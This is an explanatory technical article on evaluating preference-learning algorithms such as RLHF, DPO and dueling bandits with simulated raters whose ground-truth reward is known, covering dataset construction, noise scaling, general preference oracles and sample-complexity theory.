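# Testing preference-learning algorithms on simulated preferences with a known ground truth

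## Learning from comparisons, and why researchers simulate the rater

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses comparisons ("this one is better than that one") rather than numerical scores to estimate what people want. Chatbot developers use it to shape a language model's answers after the model's initial training on text, and engineers have also applied it to search engines and simulated robots. Researchers often try a new algorithm on artificial data first. They write a program, called a simulated rater, that answers "which of these two is better?" by a rule fixed in advance. Because they know the rule, they can calculate how far the algorithm's result falls short of the best possible one.

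In a single comparison, a language model might receive the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" and produce two responses. Response A consists of three plain sentences about sunlight, and response B goes into the physics of scattering. A rater prefers A. The prompt, the two responses and the label "A" together make one data point, and a training set holds thousands of them. One reason to ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten is that some qualities have no natural scale. Yue, Broder and colleagues point out in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* that this is true of the taste of food and the quality of a page of search results, but that people can reliably judge which of two they like better.

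In the general vocabulary of the field the prompt is a context and the response is an action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each context, so a language model is itself a policy. The reward is a number for how good an action is in its context. Nobody observes the reward in preference learning. Researchers suppose that it exists and that the labels depend on it, most often through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers action a to action b:

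P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in reward. If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the formula as a special case of a general preference model, which assigns a win probability to every pair directly, without requiring a reward.

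### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

A policy trained for reward alone would end up giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring response, and any flaw in the estimated reward would count in full. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over contexts x and over actions a drawn from the policy π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One can estimate it by drawing many responses from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

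This objective has an exact solution. The best policy π* gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β), which is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy chooses them equally often. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. With β = 0.25 it chooses A 98% of the time, and with β = 5 only 55%. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change these figures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same labels and the same best policy, so a learner does not need to distinguish them.

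Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) optimizes the objective as written. In the first stage, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, collect labels, and fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number for each prompt and response. They fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the penalty. The labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

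Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, writing the reward as β · log(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so that extra term cancels. In the example with β = 0.25, the best policy favours A by odds of about 55 to 1 where the reference policy had even odds. The logarithm of 55 is about 4, and 4 times 0.25 gives back the reward difference of 1. A policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO fits that implied reward to the labels by minimising

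L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)))]

where a is the preferred response in each pair and b the rejected one. Each training step makes a likelier relative to b, and the step is larger for pairs that the implied reward currently ranks the wrong way round. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that readers often take DPO to be free of reward modelling altogether, when it is in fact fitting a reward model in another form.

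### What human labels leave unknown

A developer can run both methods on the same human labels and obtain two policies. It is harder to tell which is closer to the best policy, π*, because the formulas assume that the raters have a reward r, which nobody can look up. The developer can check how often a trained model predicts labels held back from training, or ask more people to compare the two policies' outputs, but neither check measures the distance to π*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they used 900 human comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. No reward function for backflips existed, so they could only present videos of the result.

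Labels also take time and money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage at the time. That is modest for one training run, but comparing algorithms takes many runs because chance affects each one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for preference-based learning, tested two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of simulated rater and ten repetitions, for a total of 480 runs. At five hours of labelling per run, people would have needed 2,400 hours. Researchers usually reduce this work by running fewer trials with people. On the robot tasks, for example, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each condition with simulated labels but made only one run with human labels. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a study of agents that learn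 from a trainer's feedback, justifies using a simulated trainer partly on the grounds that tests with only a few people can mislead by chance.

Even with a large budget, the learner's error would be mixed with the raters' noise. On pairs like A and B, where the true reward difference is 1, a Bradley-Terry rater picks the worse response 27% of the time, so a learner that had found the true reward exactly would still predict only 73% of the labels. A developer who sees 73% agreement with human labels cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from noisy raters and how much from a poor model.

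Pooling comparisons from different judges can hide their preferences, a difficulty as old as the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts an example from the original 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge made five comparisons of every pair. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10, and a statistical test on them finds no clear difference between the diets because the judges' opposing preferences largely cancel out. An algorithm trained on the pooled labels would learn something close to indifference, and its designer could not tell from those labels alone whether the algorithm was at fault.

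Christiano and colleagues faced a modern version of this problem. On most of the Atari games they tried, labels from human contractors worked about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse. They suggested that where human labels did worse, the contractors had made errors, disagreed with one another or worked at an uneven pace, but they could not say how much each mattered.

Simulating the rater with a fixed rule avoids these problems. The experimenter writes down a ground-truth reward, the hidden score used to generate the simulated rater's answers, and can then score any trained policy against it. Labels cost almost nothing, so an experiment can be repeated as often as the computing budget allows. The experimenter can also switch the noise off or draw each label with a known probability, and so knows how much of a disagreement comes from the rater. Lee and colleagues say they would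 ideally have used real people but had no access to a person's true reward. Because they set the reward themselves, they could report each agent's true average return as a fraction of what the same kind of agent achieves when it trains on the reward directly.

A scripted rule also lets researchers measure human noise by comparing people's labels with the script's. In *MENTOR* (2024), a study of simulated robot and navigation tasks, human labels differed from scripted ones in 10% to 20% of cases. The disagreement may not all be carelessness, because people may also have been judging by something other than the scripted reward. Simulating the rater makes error exactly measurable, but only by replacing the person with an assumption about how people judge. Some experimenters relax this assumption by programming human-like mistakes into the simulated rater.

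### From taste tests to language models

Bradley and Terry developed their model for sensory testing, where a taster tires quickly and judges best with few samples at a time. According to Bradley, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess tournaments. Both meant it for estimating the strengths of a fixed list of items from results already collected.

Researchers then began to study algorithms that choose which comparisons to make. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) considered a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page and infers from users' clicks which method they prefer. Each comparison is a duel, and a "bandit" problem is one in which a learner must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value. This line of work used simulated raters from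 the beginning. Yue and Joachims wrote five artificial value functions over a 50-dimensional space and drew the outcome of each duel from the logistic formula. They then simulated search users with a Microsoft dataset of real queries, using the known relevance of the documents to set how likely each user was to prefer one ranking.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games whose built-in scores could serve as the hidden truth. Later work treats a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues as the standard recipe for language models. By then, testing on simulated labels was well established. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) calls generating labels from a ground-truth reward the standard approach, and cites the cost of experiments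 with people.

### How to measure the shortfall

When the ground truth is known, the natural measure of a policy is its suboptimality gap, J(π*) − J(π), which is how far its value under the objective falls below the best policy's. In the two-response example with β = 0.25, the best policy has a value of 1.83 and the untrained reference policy has a value of 1.5, so the reference policy's gap is 0.33.

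Regret is the sum of such gaps over the rounds of learning. It suits a system that serves users while it learns, because poor early choices add to it even if the final policy is excellent. A learner that stayed at the reference policy for 100 rounds would have a regret of 33.

Work on dueling bandits defines regret through win probabilities instead, since it often assumes no observable scale of reward. The regret in each round is the sum of two terms, one for each option chosen, and each term is the probability that the best option would beat the chosen one, minus one half. A learner incurs no regret in a round only if it picks the best option twice, but it learns nothing new from comparing that option with itself. Yue and Joachims add the two terms, while *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, averages them, so the same behaviour can yield regret figures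 that differ by a factor of two.

A gap can come from poor sample efficiency or from bias. An algorithm with poor sample efficiency needs many comparisons to reach a given quality, but it improves with more data. Bias here means the error that remains however many comparisons one collects, though statisticians also use the word for the average error of an estimate at a fixed sample size. Bias usually comes from misspecification, in which the true preference rule, or the best policy, lies outside the set of models the learner can represent. For example, if raters like medium-length responses best but the reward model can only represent reward as a straight-line function of length, the model will fit poorly even with unlimited comparisons, because a straight line cannot peak in the middle.

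Either the reward model or the policy can be misspecified without the other. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point to the system of Ouyang and colleagues, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The much smaller reward model may be unable to represent a reward even if the policy network can represent the best policy for that reward.

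An algorithm that learns quickly but has a large bias can lead after 500 comparisons and trail after 50,000, so an experiment that stops early can rank it above an algorithm that would do better with more data. With human labels, it is hard to tell whether there is enough data for bias to dominate. With a simulated rater, the experimenter can reproduce the effect of unlimited data by giving the learner the win probability for every pair instead of sampled labels. Shi and colleagues define unlimited data this way, and any gap that remains after exact optimisation is bias.

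## How a simulated preference dataset is built

An experimenter builds a simulated preference dataset in six steps: fix the true rule, draw the contexts, draw the set of actions, choose which pairs to compare, sample a label for each pair, and compute the best policy to measure the learner against. Published simulations follow these steps but differ in details, some of which, such as the range of the rewards, largely determine how hard the learning problem is. The simulation by Wu and colleagues is small enough to follow from start to finish. It has six actions and comes in two versions, one with a Bradley-Terry rater and one with a rater that has no underlying reward.

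### Fixing a reward

In the Bradley-Terry version, the context x and each action a are lists of five numbers between 0 and 1. The true rule is a 5 × 5 matrix W. Wu and colleagues draw its 25 entries uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start and keep them fixed. The reward is

r(x, a) = x′Wa = Σ xᵢ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ

where the sum runs over all 25 combinations of i and j. In any one context, this amounts to five weights, one for each coordinate of the action, and the reward is the weighted sum of the coordinates. A new context brings new weights, so different actions can be best in different contexts. All the weights are positive, though, so an action that is larger than another in every coordinate has the higher reward whatever the context.

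Wu and colleagues assume in their theory that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they give the same range when they describe the experiment. But the printed formula can produce larger rewards. It adds 25 products, each of three independent numbers that average 1/2, so each product averages 1/8. The reward therefore averages 25/8, or about 3.1, and could reach 25.

The high average does not harm learning, because only differences in reward matter. The spread matters more. The root-mean-square difference in reward between two randomly drawn actions is about 1.2, and at that difference a Bradley-Terry rater picks the better action 77% of the time. Dividing all rewards by 25 would bring them into the assumed range, but it would shrink the typical difference to 0.05, at which the rater would pick the better action only 51% of the time. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which scale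 the original code used.

### Reward scale as noise

A smaller example shows the effect of scale more clearly. Suppose that in some context the actions A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these win probabilities, and the second row shows what happens when the experimenter multiplies every reward by 4:

| Rewards of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
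|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Both rows rank the actions in the same order, with B halfway between the other two, but the second rater makes far fewer errors. A learner that compares A with B repeatedly and takes the majority answer needs about 43 comparisons with the first rater, but only three with the second, to be right 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate setting for noise, so the scale of the rewards also determines how reliable the rater is. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rater is wrong at least 27% of the time on every pair.

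Multiplying the rewards by 4 also changes the best policy. If the reference policy is uniform and the penalty β is 1, the best policy chooses A 51% of the time with the first set of rewards and 87% of the time with the second. An experimenter who wants to change only the noise can multiply β by 4 as well, so that the best policy again chooses A 51% of the time. All suboptimality gaps are then four times as large because the unit of reward has changed, so the experimenter needs to divide them by 4 before comparing them with gaps from the first set.

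### Fixing a rule without rewards

For the second version of their experiment, Wu and colleagues need a general pairwise oracle, a rule that gives a win probability for every pair directly. They build it from a tensor M, a 5 × 5 × 5 block of numbers that one can picture as five 5 × 5 matrices in a stack. They draw all 125 entries uniformly between 0 and 1. Given a context x, they multiply each matrix in the stack by the corresponding coordinate of x and add the results, which leaves a single 5 × 5 matrix, written xM. The win probability is

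P(a beats b) = a′(xM)b / (a′(xM)b + b′(xM)a)

The numerator is a score for a against b, and the denominator is that score plus the score for b against a, so the two win probabilities add up to one. In a two-dimensional version with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the score for a is the top-right entry of the matrix and the score for b is the bottom-left entry. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, a beats b 60% of the time. One action can be favoured over another only if mirror-image entries differ, so a symmetric matrix would make every pair an exact tie.

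In the full-sized version, each score is a sum of 125 positive products and averages about 7.8, but the two scores for a pair typically differ by only about 0.5. Most win probabilities are therefore within a few percentage points of 50%, and a typical one is about 52%. A learner that picks the action with more wins would need roughly 1,700 comparisons of such a pair to identify the better action 95% of the time. Allowing negative entries in M would spread out the probabilities, but the ratio could then fall below 0 or rise above 1.

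A general oracle can represent cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, but a reward cannot. The draw also doesn't guarantee that a given tensor produces a cycle among the six actions, so an experimenter who wants to study cycles has to check each draw or construct them deliberately.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoid the crowding around one half by setting the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and the logistic function converts them back to p. Each item is described by a list of features φ, and the log-odds that the first item is preferred to the second are φ₁′Θφ₂. The matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so swapping the two items flips the sign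 of the log-odds. The logistic function keeps the probability between 0 and 1 however large the entries of Θ are.

They then scale Θ to a chosen overall size, 5 for an experiment with 20 items and 10 for one with 40, which sets the noise level. At size 5, one item can beat another with a probability of at most about 97%. Θ has rank 2, so only two directions in the feature space affect the result, and each item can be treated as a point on a plane. Three items form a cycle exactly when the triangle between their points surrounds the origin, so here too, whether cycles occur depends on the items' features.

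### Telling the two kinds of rule apart

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one action beats another equal the difference in their rewards. The log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C therefore equal those of A beating C. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the log-odds don't add up this way for even one set of three actions, no reward function fits. If they add up for every set of three, one can recover every win probability by assigning a reward of 0 to any one action and giving each of the others a reward equal to its log-odds of beating that action.

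Suppose the experimenter changes only the last probability in the example, so that A beats C 62% of the time instead of 73%. The log-odds along the chain still sum to 1, but the log-odds of A against C are now 0.5, so the rule is no longer Bradley-Terry. There is no cycle, since A still beats B and C, and B still beats C. Lowering the last probability to 38% would create one. An experimenter who looks only for cycles will therefore miss rules that violate the Bradley-Terry model but still rank the actions consistently.

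*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits any set of preferences into differences in score and a cyclic part that goes around in loops. Its comparisons have numerical outcomes, but the same algebra applies to log-odds. When A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, each with log-odds of 0.5, the score differences are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The cyclic part is 1/6 on each step of the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Singh and Davidov call a set of three cyclical whenever its log-odds do not sum to zero around the loop, even if the order is consistent, as it is here. A Bradley-Terry learner that saw the three pairs equally often would settle on win probabilities of about 58%, 58% and 66%, and more data would not bring it closer to the true 62% for all three.

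The tensor oracle almost always fails the test. It would pass if xM were the product of two vectors u and v, with entries uᵢvⱼ, because the scores would then factorise and the oracle would be a Bradley-Terry model with reward log(u·a / v·a). A random matrix practically never has that form. The family of tensor oracles also does not, in general, include the Bradley-Terry rule with reward x′Wa. Wu and colleagues' two versions therefore have unrelated ground truths, and a difference in results between the versions may not be due to the presence or absence of a reward.

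The experimenter knows a simulated rater's probabilities and can apply the test exactly. When only labels are available, a failure to add up may be sampling noise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a statistical test for this case. It proves that if a dataset has k comparisons for every pair of n items, the smallest departure from Bradley-Terry that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk).

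The choice of pairs also matters. Singh and Davidov show that their test can detect nothing if the compared pairs contain no closed loop. If a dataset compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C, some set of scores will fit it perfectly however the rater behaves.

### Drawing contexts and actions

Wu and colleagues draw six actions once per run and a new context for every round. Each action and each context is a list of five numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeat the experiment five times and report the average and standard deviation. The same six actions are available in every round, and they make only 15 distinct pairs in any context. A language model, by contrast, has vastly more possible responses, and good responses to one prompt are mostly useless for another.

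*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses two generators. The simpler one has a single context and ten actions, often called arms, each with an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the rewards are independent, comparing two arms gives no information about the other eight without further comparisons.

Cen and colleagues' second generator has 50 actions, and each context is a pair of numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. A small neural network with fixed weights takes the context and the identity of the action and produces ten features. The true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner is given the features, so it only has to find the ten weights. The reward can therefore depend on the context in complicated, nonlinear ways while the learning problem remains linear. Cen and colleagues average both experiments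 over 50 runs, ten times as many as Wu and colleagues.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, simulate a problem with two groups of raters. The learner has to maximise one group's reward while keeping the other's average reward above a floor. They use 100 prompts with ten actions each. For each prompt and action, they draw a feature vector from a normal distribution and scale it to length one. They also draw a hidden weight vector for each group, scaled to length one, and compute the group's reward as the dot product of its weight vector and the feature vector.

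Every reward then lies between −1 and 1, but the labels become noisier as the number of features d grows, because the typical difference in reward between two random actions is √(2/d). With 8 features the difference is 0.5 and the rater picks the better action 62% of the time, while with 50 features it is 0.2 and the rater picks the better action 55% of the time. Raising d to make the problem more realistic therefore also makes the rater less reliable, unless the experimenter enlarges the weight vectors.

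The table compares the generators. The last column gives the probability that the better action wins when two actions differ by the typical amount for a randomly drawn pair.

| Generator | Contexts | Actions | True rule | Typical win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, with reward | New uniform vector each round | 6, fixed | x′Wa, as printed | 77% |
| Wu and colleagues, general | New uniform vector each round | 6, fixed | Ratio of tensor scores | 52% |
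| Cen and colleagues, arms | One | 10 | Independent uniform rewards | 60% |
| Cen and colleagues, contextual | Two normal numbers | 50 | Linear in features from a fixed network | Depends on the network's weights |
| Latham and Moharrami | 100 prompts | 10 per prompt | Linear in unit-length features, two groups | 62% with 8 features, 55% with 50 |

### Choosing which pairs to compare

The learner receives a fixed set of comparisons in an offline experiment and helps choose the comparisons during training in an online one. Wu and colleagues' main algorithm is online. In each round, it draws one action from the learner's current policy and the other from the reference policy, obtains a label, refits the model to all the labels so far and updates the current policy. The reference policy never changes, so it keeps supplying actions that the current policy might stop producing. Cen and colleagues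 draw both actions from the current policy in their online experiments, with five comparisons per round, and both from the reference policy in their offline experiments.

When the two actions in a pair are drawn independently, they are sometimes the same action, and the label is then random and carries no information. This happens in one pair out of six on average if the policy is uniform over six actions. If the policy strongly favours one action, it happens in most pairs, and few of the labels in the dataset may compare different actions.

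Latham and Moharrami use a constant, η₀, to control coverage, or how well the compared pairs include the actions a good policy would choose. They draw both actions in a pair from a behaviour policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(s/η₀), where s is a score for the action. For three actions with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the first action gets 51% of the draws when η₀ = 1. When η₀ = 0.1, it gets 99%, so nearly every pair compares the first action with itself.

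A second setting, w, controls which group's preferences the behaviour policy favours. The score s is computed from a mixture of the two groups' weight vectors, with a share w for the group whose reward the learner maximises and 1 − w for the group that the floor protects. At w = 0.9 the data consist mostly of actions that the first group likes, and at w = 0.3 the second group's preferences dominate.

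The two settings affect the rest of the experiment because the behaviour policy is also the reference policy in the learner's objective. Changing w therefore changes both the data and the best policy. Latham and Moharrami also recalculate the floor each time w changes, and warn that their comparisons across values of w do not isolate the effect of coverage. A cleaner design would keep one reference policy in the objective and vary only the distribution of the pairs, which their theory allows.

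For each random seed, they generate 3,000 comparisons in advance, then train the learner on the first 300, the first 600 and so on. Each larger dataset contains all the smaller ones, so chance differences between separate datasets do not obscure the effect of adding data.

### Sampling the labels

For each chosen pair, the program computes the probability that the first action wins and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below that probability, the first action wins. Over 1,000 comparisons of A and B in the example, A wins about 622 times. The learner can recover the difference in reward from that frequency, since log(0.622/0.378) is about 0.5.

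The experimenter could instead always mark the action with the higher reward as the winner. These labels contain no errors, but they discard the size of the reward differences. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of these differences, so a learner cannot recover it from any number of such labels. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the labels also makes the estimated reward differences grow indefinitely unless something else limits them, because larger differences always make error-free labels more probable.

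The error rate of Bradley-Terry labels approaches zero as the experimenter multiplies the rewards by larger numbers. When the rewards of two actions differ by 8, the label favors the worse action about once in 3,000 comparisons. A dataset of ordinary size would probably contain no such label for that pair, so a learner could not distinguish a difference of 8 from one of 80. A moderate amount of noise therefore helps a learner that must estimate how much better one action is, though it slows down a learner that only needs the order.

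*Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) uses both kinds of label. The items come from real datasets that give each one a numerical value, such as a football player's market price. To imitate an expert, the program samples labels using one of two formulas for the probability that an item wins. The first divides the item's value by the pair's total value, so a player priced at 60 million beats one priced at 40 million 60% of the time. The second applies the logistic function to the difference in values.

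The first formula gives the same probability in any currency, but the second depends heavily on the unit of price. If prices are in millions, the difference is 20 and the more expensive player is practically certain to win, but if they are in hundreds of millions, the difference is 0.2 and that player wins 55% of the time. Both are Bradley-Terry models, since the first is equivalent to using the logarithm of the price as the reward.

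Before consulting this simulated expert, Fayazbakhsh and colleagues train their model on labels without noise. They score each item by the first principal component, the weighted combination of its features that varies most across the dataset, and always mark the item with the higher score as the winner. These labels require no expert time and give the model a rough initial ranking, which the researchers then correct using the sampled labels. Other experimenters deliberately add errors to the labels to imitate particular human failings.

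### Computing the best policy

When the ground truth is a reward function and there are few actions, the program can compute the best policy from its exact solution. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, this requires six exponentials per context. If there are 100 equally likely prompts, the experimenter can also calculate the policy's average value exactly. With continuous contexts, the best policy in each context is still exact, but the experimenter has to estimate its average value from a sample of contexts.

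Notation differs between papers. Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, while Latham and Moharrami write η for β itself. The value of β also varies widely. Cen and colleagues use β = 5 in their online contextual experiment and β = 1 elsewhere, to make the differences between methods easier to see. Latham and Moharrami use 0.05. A reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies an action's odds by 1.1 when β is 5, by 1.6 when it is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.05. When β is 5, even the best policy stays close to the reference, so an untrained policy already scores well.

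The floor in Latham and Moharrami's problem adds one unknown, a weight λ. The best policy has the usual form, but with the reward r₁ + λr₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards and λ is set so that the policy just meets the floor. Latham and Moharrami find λ numerically from the true rewards. With a floor, the experimenter must also fix the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to the protected group's reward for every action can lift a policy over the floor without changing any of that group's labels.

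A general oracle offers no reward to maximise, so "best" needs another definition. Wu and colleagues set two policies against each other. Each policy tries to win as many comparisons as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy is the one at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing. (Without the penalty, this is the minimax winner.) It satisfies

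π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π))

where P(a beats π) is the chance that a beats an action drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides, so no direct formula exists. Wu and colleagues start from a guess, compute each action's win rate against it, use the win rates to form a new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The suboptimality gap also needs a new definition. It is now how far a learned policy's penalised score against its strongest opponent falls below one half, which by symmetry is the equilibrium policy's score against itself. With η = 1 and win rates of 52% and 48%, the equilibrium raises the odds of the stronger action by only about 4%, so the tensor oracle's best policy is nearly identical to the reference policy and the gaps a learner has to close are very small.

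The repeated calculation converged in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but it can become unstable when the penalty is weak, because a tiny change in a win rate then changes the policy greatly. Lee, Hong and colleagues test values of η up to 10,000. They first solve the problem under a strong penalty, then weaken the penalty in steps, starting each calculation from the previous solution and moving only part of the way at each update.

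## What theory predicts about how many comparisons are needed

A theorem about a preference-learning algorithm typically gives the rate at which error falls as the number of comparisons grows, and a simulation can check that rate. For example, the error may halve when the number of comparisons quadruples. The rates for complicated problems build on the case where a rater repeatedly compares the same two actions.

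### One pair, many comparisons

Suppose a Bradley-Terry rater compares A with B n times. If A wins a fraction p̂ of the comparisons, the learner estimates the difference in reward as log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Chance moves p̂ away from the true win probability p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), and a small error in p̂ becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the log-odds. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated difference, which is the typical size of its random error:

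1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

With a true difference of 1, p is 0.73, and 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.23. Halving that error takes 400 comparisons.

Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information in one comparison. It is largest, at 0.25, when the two actions are equally good. At a difference of 4 it is only 0.018, so the learner needs about 14 times as many comparisons to estimate the difference as precisely as it would for an equal pair. A few comparisons of a lopsided pair usually show which action is better, but almost every label is the same, so the labels give little information about how much better it is.

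### Many actions with shared features

With many actions, a learner cannot compare every pair hundreds of times, so it has to apply what it learns from one pair to others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. It shows that if the weights are estimated by maximum likelihood from n comparisons, the typical error in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is of order √(d/n).

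This guarantee covers only pairs like those in the dataset. Suppose the features are length and politeness, and a dataset has 1,000 comparisons of closely matched responses. In 990 of them, the responses differ only in length, by one unit, and in the other 10 they differ only in politeness, by one unit. The standard error is about 0.06 for the weight on length and 0.63 for the weight on politeness. If no pair differed in politeness, the learner could not estimate that weight from any number of comparisons.

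Poorly measured directions can lead to bad choices when the learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward. An action that wins its only comparison by chance can look better than one that has won most of its many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any sample size above one, there are problems in which picking the highest estimate without a KL penalty has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1. They also analyse a pessimistic rule, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. Its shortfall is of order √(d/n), provided the data cover the best policy's actions well enough.

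### Rewards up to a constant

Adding a constant to every reward in a context does not change any win probability, so comparisons within contexts cannot reveal that constant, however many are collected. They can show that response A answers a prompt better than response B does, but not whether A answers its prompt better than response C answers a different one.

Win probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so an experimenter scoring an estimated reward has to disregard any constant added to all the rewards in a context. If the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the estimates are 3, 2.5 and 2, the mean squared error is 4, even though the estimates imply exactly the right win probabilities and the right best policy. Shifting both sets of rewards to average zero in each context removes this error. The suboptimality gap needs no such correction because the constant cancels.

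The constant can also cause problems for an algorithm that uses the overall level of reward. Cen and colleagues' online algorithm favours reward functions under which the best policy has a high value. Adding 100 to every reward would raise that value by 100 without changing the fit to the labels, so the estimated rewards could increase without limit. They prevent this by requiring the average reward under a fixed policy to be zero.

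### Regret of order √T

Cen and colleagues' online algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it favours poorly known actions that might be good until it has evidence against them. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T, so a run 100 times as long has about ten times the regret. The standard error of the reward estimates after t rounds is about 1/√t, so each round adds about that much regret, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is close to 2√T. The offline version has a gap of order 1/√n after n comparisons.

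Without a KL penalty, no algorithm can improve on this √T rate in the worst case. If two rewards differ by about 1/√T, T comparisons are barely enough to tell which is higher, so the learner loses about 1/√T in a large share of the rounds. However, the worst-case problem changes with T. On a fixed problem with a clear best action, the regret of standard optimistic bandit algorithms eventually grows only as log T. A flattening regret curve in a single simulation therefore doesn't contradict the √T result.

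Many earlier bounds for comparisons also contained a large multiplier, κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs, where p is the probability that one action in the pair is preferred to the other. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that κ exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. Their algorithm adds the estimated rewards of the two actions in each pair to a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between those rewards, and picks the pair with the highest total. The bonus is zero when an action is compared with itself. For linear rewards, the regret is of order d√T, which matches a known lower bound, plus a term κd³ that hardly grows with T.

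The multiplier drops out of the main term because a good learner ends up comparing near-best actions with one another, and comparisons that are close to ties give the most information. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as efficient as direct observations of reward. This is consistent with the single-pair formula, which gives a standard error of 2/√n for n comparisons of two equally good actions. Splitting n numerical scores evenly between the actions gives the same standard error if the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.

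The separate term is large at any realistic sample size. With ten features and κ = 22,000, it is about 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the √T term exceeds it only after about five trillion rounds. The theorem establishes how regret grows in the long run, but it is little help in predicting regret after 2,000 rounds.

### Why a KL penalty allows faster rates

Small errors in the estimated reward do much less harm under a KL penalty. Take two actions with rewards 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. A learner that overestimates the reward difference by 0.2 chooses the better action 77% of the time instead of the optimal 73%, and its suboptimality gap is 0.0037. With an overestimate of 0.1, the gap is 0.00095. Halving the error cuts the gap to about a quarter because the objective is nearly flat around its peak.

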